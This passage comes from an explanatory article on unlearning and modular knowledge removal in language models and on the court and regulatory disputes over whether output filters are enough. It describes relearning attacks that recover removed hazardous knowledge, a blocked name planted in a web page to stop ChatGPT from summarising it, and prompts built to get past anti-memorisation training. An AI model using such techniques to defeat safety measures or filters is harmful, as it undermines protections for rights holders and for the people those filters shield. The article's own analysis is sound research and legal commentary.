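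At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining would take. This excludes the computation already used to train the original model. The saving in labels was larger, since UNDO needed labels for only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, while perfect filtering requires checking all of it.

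Those results come from small models that learned English and Korean, or arithmetic. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, UNDO made hazardous knowledge from the WMDP subjects harder to relearn, but lowered the general MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of its original training data. A company that already distils its large models into cheaper ones could add the suppression step at little extra cost. Unlike GRAM, UNDO produces only one version of the model per run.

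### Knowledge that resists separation

Nobody has shown that these methods work in a leading commercial model. The largest model tested with GRAM had 5 billion weights. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will. Researchers also don't know whether the separation would survive alignment tuning, which could spread knowledge of a subject beyond its module.

The main results for GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking measure how well the models predict text. This usually tracks other abilities, but it doesn't show whether a model could answer a virologist's question or help someone carry out an experiment. Shilov and colleagues note that their models were too small for a test like WMDP to be meaningful. The attacks were also modest. Half a million tokens per subject is about a 600th of what O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. Roland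 and colleagues expect that a more determined attacker would partly recover the removed subjects, as with filtering.

Some dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon, so a model might reconstruct some of what a narrow filter removed. They think gradient routing could in principle confine a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it.

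GRAM's subjects were fairly easy to separate. Lisp looks unlike other programming languages, and virology papers have their own vocabulary. In the sample sentences that Roland and colleagues examined, deleting a module mainly made specialist terms harder to predict and left ordinary words almost unaffected. Separating vaccine research from weapons research would be much harder, since both use the same terms and many of the same facts, and GRAM doesn't attempt it. A vetted laboratory that gets the virology module gets all of it, including whatever could help with a weapon. The developer therefore still has to decide whom to trust, and may still want a classifier guard on that version.

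The protection also depends on whether a company deletes a module or only switches it off. If it deletes the sensitive modules before releasing an open-weight model, downloaders never receive them. But a company that switches modules on and off for different customers has to keep them all, so a thief who copied the complete weights would get the knowledge in every module.

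## Legal disputes over whether hiding is enough

Someone who objects to what a language model has learned may want the model to stop producing it or may want it removed from the weights. The law doesn't always treat these as the same request. Bogen and colleagues point out that a demand to delete personal data under European law may have nothing to do with what a model outputs. Developers have mostly suppressed outputs. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary of a meeting between researchers and data-protection regulators, reports that companies were not routinely using unlearning in mid-2025 and relied on filters instead. People have challenged suppression under privacy and copyright law.

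### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. Users found that several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

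OpenAI didn't explain each name, but some of these people had complained about ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue for defamation in 2023 because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he had in fact helped expose the crime. Turley, an American law professor, had written about an answer that falsely accused him of sexual harassment. Scorza, a board member of Italy's data-protection authority, had reportedly made a request to OpenAI under European privacy law.

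ChatGPT often stopped mid-sentence, which suggests that an output filter was looking for the exact name. Such a filter can't distinguish between people who share a name, so it also blocked answers about other people called David Mayer. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class couldn't use ChatGPT to sort the class list. A website owner could hide a blocked name in a page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it. The filter didn't change the weights, and an answer that described Hood without naming him could still get through.

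### Correction and erasure under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (Article 16) and, in certain circumstances, to have their data erased (Article 17). The right to erasure applies, for example, if a company processed the data unlawfully, but there are exceptions for purposes such as free expression. Machine-learning researchers often assume that Article 17 covers a trained model as well as its training data, but Bogen and colleagues note that this is still under debate. They consider it extreme to delete a whole model at one person's request, since the model also learned from the data of thousands of others.

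The Austrian privacy group noyb has argued in two complaints that blocking an answer is not enough. Both rely on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it couldn't block the date from answers to prompts containing the person's name without also blocking everything else about that person.

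In March 2025 noyb filed the second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had told him that he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children, and had mixed this with correct details about his family and home town. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI connected it to web search. But noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and that a company can't hide false information from users while continuing to process it internally.

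This argument is stronger for some kinds of data than others. ChatGPT probably made up the murders while composing its answer, so the weights may contain no false statement to erase. A model retrained without any page that mentioned Holmen might still invent something about him. But ChatGPT could hardly have produced all the correct details by chance, so a request for erasure could reasonably cover those.

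*Forget Me Not?*, an article on unlearning and privacy law by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, finds that suppression takes few resources but is often too imprecise to fully satisfy Article 17. They recommend exact methods, such as retraining, for legally significant requests and filters for everyday use. They would also match the remedy to the harm, deleting the whole model only in serious cases. Exact methods still depend on finding every copy of the data, and even an address can be written in many ways, as Gray and Smith point out.

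### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so whether it applies to a model itself depends on whether the model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority took the view that large language models do not. On that view, people can exercise their rights over the training data and the outputs, but not over the weights.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, rejected such a general answer in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if anyone is very unlikely to extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and also very unlikely to obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must decide case by case, considering every means that the developer or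 anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The Board expects developers to test their models against known attacks, including attempts to make them regurgitate training data. An output filter can count in a hosted model's favour because it makes queries less likely to reveal personal data. A developer would find it harder to show that an open-weight model is anonymous, even if its weights were identical to the hosted model's.

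The Board gives no figure for how unlikely extraction must be, so national authorities have considerable discretion. If a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data, the opinion allows an authority to order the developer to delete the data or even the model.

### Nine songs in the weights

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. It won most of its case before the Munich Regional Court I, or Landgericht (LG) München I, on 11 November 2025. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court held that having the lyrics in the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o infringed copyright, and that reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers was a separate infringement.

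OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in its training data. With web search turned off, GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT simple prompts, such as asking for the words or chorus of a particular song. The lyrics it gave were recognisable but imperfect. For the song "36 Grad", ChatGPT gave the 25-word chorus exactly and then made up a verse.

OpenAI replied that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying its prompts several times and by setting up custom versions of ChatGPT as experts on lyrics. To show how far a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted a puzzle of 13 small tasks, such as multiplying six by six, whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the puzzle supported GEMA, because GEMA's questions had supplied none of the words, while OpenAI had needed elaborate instructions to produce a few lines without relying on memorisation. They also ruled out coincidence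 because the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

That conclusion seems sound for the passages that ChatGPT reproduced. However, the court also said that the model had absorbed the lyrics completely. For "36 Grad" the main evidence was one chorus, which shows that the model had memorised the chorus but gives little evidence about the verses. This gap in the evidence matters less because the order prohibits copying the lyrics in whole or in part.

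### Why the court called the weights a copy

Under German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with technical aids. The EU directive behind that law covers copies "in any form". An MP3 file is a copy of a song even though compression discards part of the sound, and some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. The court therefore didn't require GEMA to find a separate record of each song among the weights. It was enough that the model could generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduced the lyrics.

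The judges added that a work can be present as a copy even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. This part of the reasoning most directly weakens a defence based on filters because, if it is right, a model would still contain an infringing copy even if a filter blocked every lyric. But the court didn't need the point to decide the case, since simple prompts had produced the lyrics, and it acknowledged that one leading commentary disagrees.

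OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling training data, but not copies that remain in the model, because these serve no further analysis. The court said that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't allow them to train on protected works at all.

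The court prohibited both kinds of infringement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI asked for at least six months to comply. The judges refused, noting that GEMA had sent a formal warning a year earlier and that OpenAI itself estimated that training a new model would take six months. They also mentioned that OpenAI could buy a licence. A better filter would help OpenAI comply with the order about outputs but not the one about the weights.

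### OpenAI's objections and the appeal

OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts. It said that the weights reflect patterns learned from the whole training set, and that no group of weights represents a particular song. It also argued that a sequence of words gets a probability only when the model processes a prompt, so the user's request helps to create the text. OpenAI repeated its main point after the judgment, and Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported in April that the company believed the court had misunderstood how models work.

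Even so, the model must have kept enough information to turn a song's title into 25 consecutive words of its chorus. In the court's view, it didn't matter whether this was called storing, copying or reflecting, as long as the lyrics could be reproduced.

OpenAI also told the court that it adjusts a model's weights after pretraining to prevent unwanted output, but that it can't prevent all repetition of training text. It said that training can't be undone and that current research offers no way to unlearn a particular text. Much of the research on unlearning supports this. The argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the lyrics aren't in the model, though OpenAI could answer that it was referring to the general influence of training.

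OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, Music Week reported. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* described the appeal as still pending after GEMA's next victory, in July 2026. It also said the EU's Court of Justice was due to rule in September on *Like Company*, a Hungarian case that raises related questions. The Munich judges had decided not to send questions to that court because, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, they saw no doubt about how EU law applied. But they acknowledged in the same judgment that no supreme court had settled the matter and that legal scholars had reached no clear consensus.

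### Suno's music generator

GEMA's second case was against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs on request. On 31 July 2026 the same chamber of the Munich court again ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The court issued separate orders for different stages of the process (LG München I, 2026). The right-hand column covers whether a perfect output filter would be enough to comply with each order.

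| What the court prohibited | Would a perfect filter be enough? |
|---|---|
| Copying the songs in the United States to train a model | No |
| Storing them in Germany as a model's parameters | No |
| Communicating them to the public by offering the model | Possibly, if users could no longer retrieve them |
| Reproducing and publishing altered versions as outputs | Yes |

The second order could apply in Germany because Suno's model was stored on servers there to give German users faster responses. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges again compared the model with JPEG and MP3 files, reasoning that a model contains a copy of a work if people can get the original out of it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the judges again ruled that the exception for text and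 data mining doesn't cover memorised works.

GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but nothing about the melody or harmony. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but only four times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA chose the clearest result for each song but maintained that the others infringed too.

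Choosing the best of 176 attempts exaggerates how often an ordinary user would hear the original tune. This selection matters less when judging what the model has stored, since one long and close match may be enough to rule out chance. Some similarity would be likely even if the model had not stored the tune, because the lyrics limit the rhythm and the requested style limits the sound. But GEMA argued that the words influence only which syllables are stressed.

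In response to the ruling, Suno said it had trained its models to create new songs and had built protections into its platform. GEMA had already told the court that these protections didn't exist when it sued and could only stop the system from repeating songs, not from memorising them. Suno was considering an appeal, and the judgment was not yet final when the law firms reported on it.

### A contrary ruling in England

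On 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London rejected the idea that an image generator was itself an unlawful copy. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts in question, which already gave Getty much of what it could have won on that claim.

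Getty's remaining argument concerned importing the model. British law prohibits dealing in an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that software could be such an article, but held that a model that has never stored or reproduced any of the protected works is not an infringing copy of them. In December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on this point.

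The Freelance describes the Suno judgment as directly contradicting this ruling. The courts reached opposite results, but on different facts. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could recite particular lyrics, whereas Getty had not tried to prove that Stable Diffusion's weights contained its photographs. An English court with evidence like GEMA's might decide differently, although it would be applying a different statute.

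### Filters in the American cases

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in favour of AI companies on whether training a language model on books is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Both judges considered how little of the books' text reached users.

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of their books. He still found the training to be fair use. Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users that filtered inputs and outputs, and the authors didn't allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. Alsup said they would have had a different case if users had seen infringing outputs.

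The Munich court took almost the opposite approach, holding that copies in the weights were an infringement whether or not anyone saw them. In San Francisco, such copies didn't prevent a finding of fair use, and the filter helped to keep the outputs out of the dispute. But Alsup found that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated books, and Anthropic later settled the claims over those books for $1.5 billion.

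Before the lawsuit *Kadrey v Meta*, Meta had trained its Llama models to avoid repeating their training data. Even with prompts designed to get around this, expert witnesses couldn't make Llama produce more than about 50 words from any book by the authors suing Meta. Judge Vince Chhabria therefore rejected the argument that Llama harmed the authors by reproducing their work.

The judge ruled for Meta but stressed that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of another harm, that large numbers of machine-written books would reduce sales of human ones. He thought this argument could succeed in many other cases. A filter against copying would not prevent this harm, because the competing books need not repeat any sentences from the originals.

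The court's finding about Llama applies only to the books and tests presented to it. Other experiments have extracted long passages of other books from Llama and from commercial chatbots, which shows that the result can depend heavily on the book and the method. US appeals courts have not yet settled whether training generative AI is fair use.

### Should liability follow outputs or storage?

One argument for judging a company by what users can obtain from its model is that outputs usually cause the harm. Text stored in a model's weights doesn't reduce a novel's sales if users can't get it out. Hood's main complaint was that people using ChatGPT got answers calling him a criminal. A company can also respond quickly to a rule about outputs, because adding a song to a filter takes much less time than training a new model.

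Outputs are also easier to prove than stored copies. A claimant can save a chatbot's answer and show it to a judge, but measuring what a hosted model has stored often requires access that only the developer has. Courts would then have to decide how much memorisation counts as a copy. Researchers can detect traces of a passage that the model would almost never produce in full, and it would be odd to treat such a trace like a chorus that the model reproduces on request.

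However, a rule about outputs has to specify whose attempts to extract text count. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible because GEMA's prompts were simple, and suggested that responsibility might pass to a user who provokes an infringing answer. Shifting responsibility to the user seems fair when the user supplies most of the text, as in OpenAI's puzzle, but less fair to the author when the user only has to get past a filter and the model supplies the rest.

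A filter protects people only while the company keeps it running, which is one reason to judge a model by what it stores. The company may change the filter or release the weights, or someone may steal them. At least one of the experts in Gray and Smith's summary argued similarly that regulators should care about what a model stores, regardless of what it routinely outputs, because people can get around suppression filters. The Munich judges also thought it wrong for authors to bear the risk of memorisation when only the developer controls the training.

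This approach can require something no one knows how to do. If a developer can't reliably remove a text from a finished model, it has to retrain the model without the text, buy a licence or withdraw the model. Large companies can afford these options more easily than small ones. A person whom ChatGPT has defamed may still need a filter even after the model is retrained. One expert at the meeting suggested considering alternatives to unlearning, such as paying or crediting people for their data. That could work for songwriters, who often want a licence fee, but it would do little for someone who wants a false accusation to disappear.

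The European Data Protection Board's test falls between the two approaches. It depends on what someone could extract by means they are reasonably likely to use, so it takes account of hidden data without treating every trace as equally serious. If such a test applied to copyright, a company could rely on a strong filter around a hosted model, but would have to do much more before releasing the weights. Different rights would also need different experiments. Gray and Smith's experts advised checking for verbatim repetition when a measure is meant to prevent copying, and for the facts in any wording when it is meant to protect privacy.
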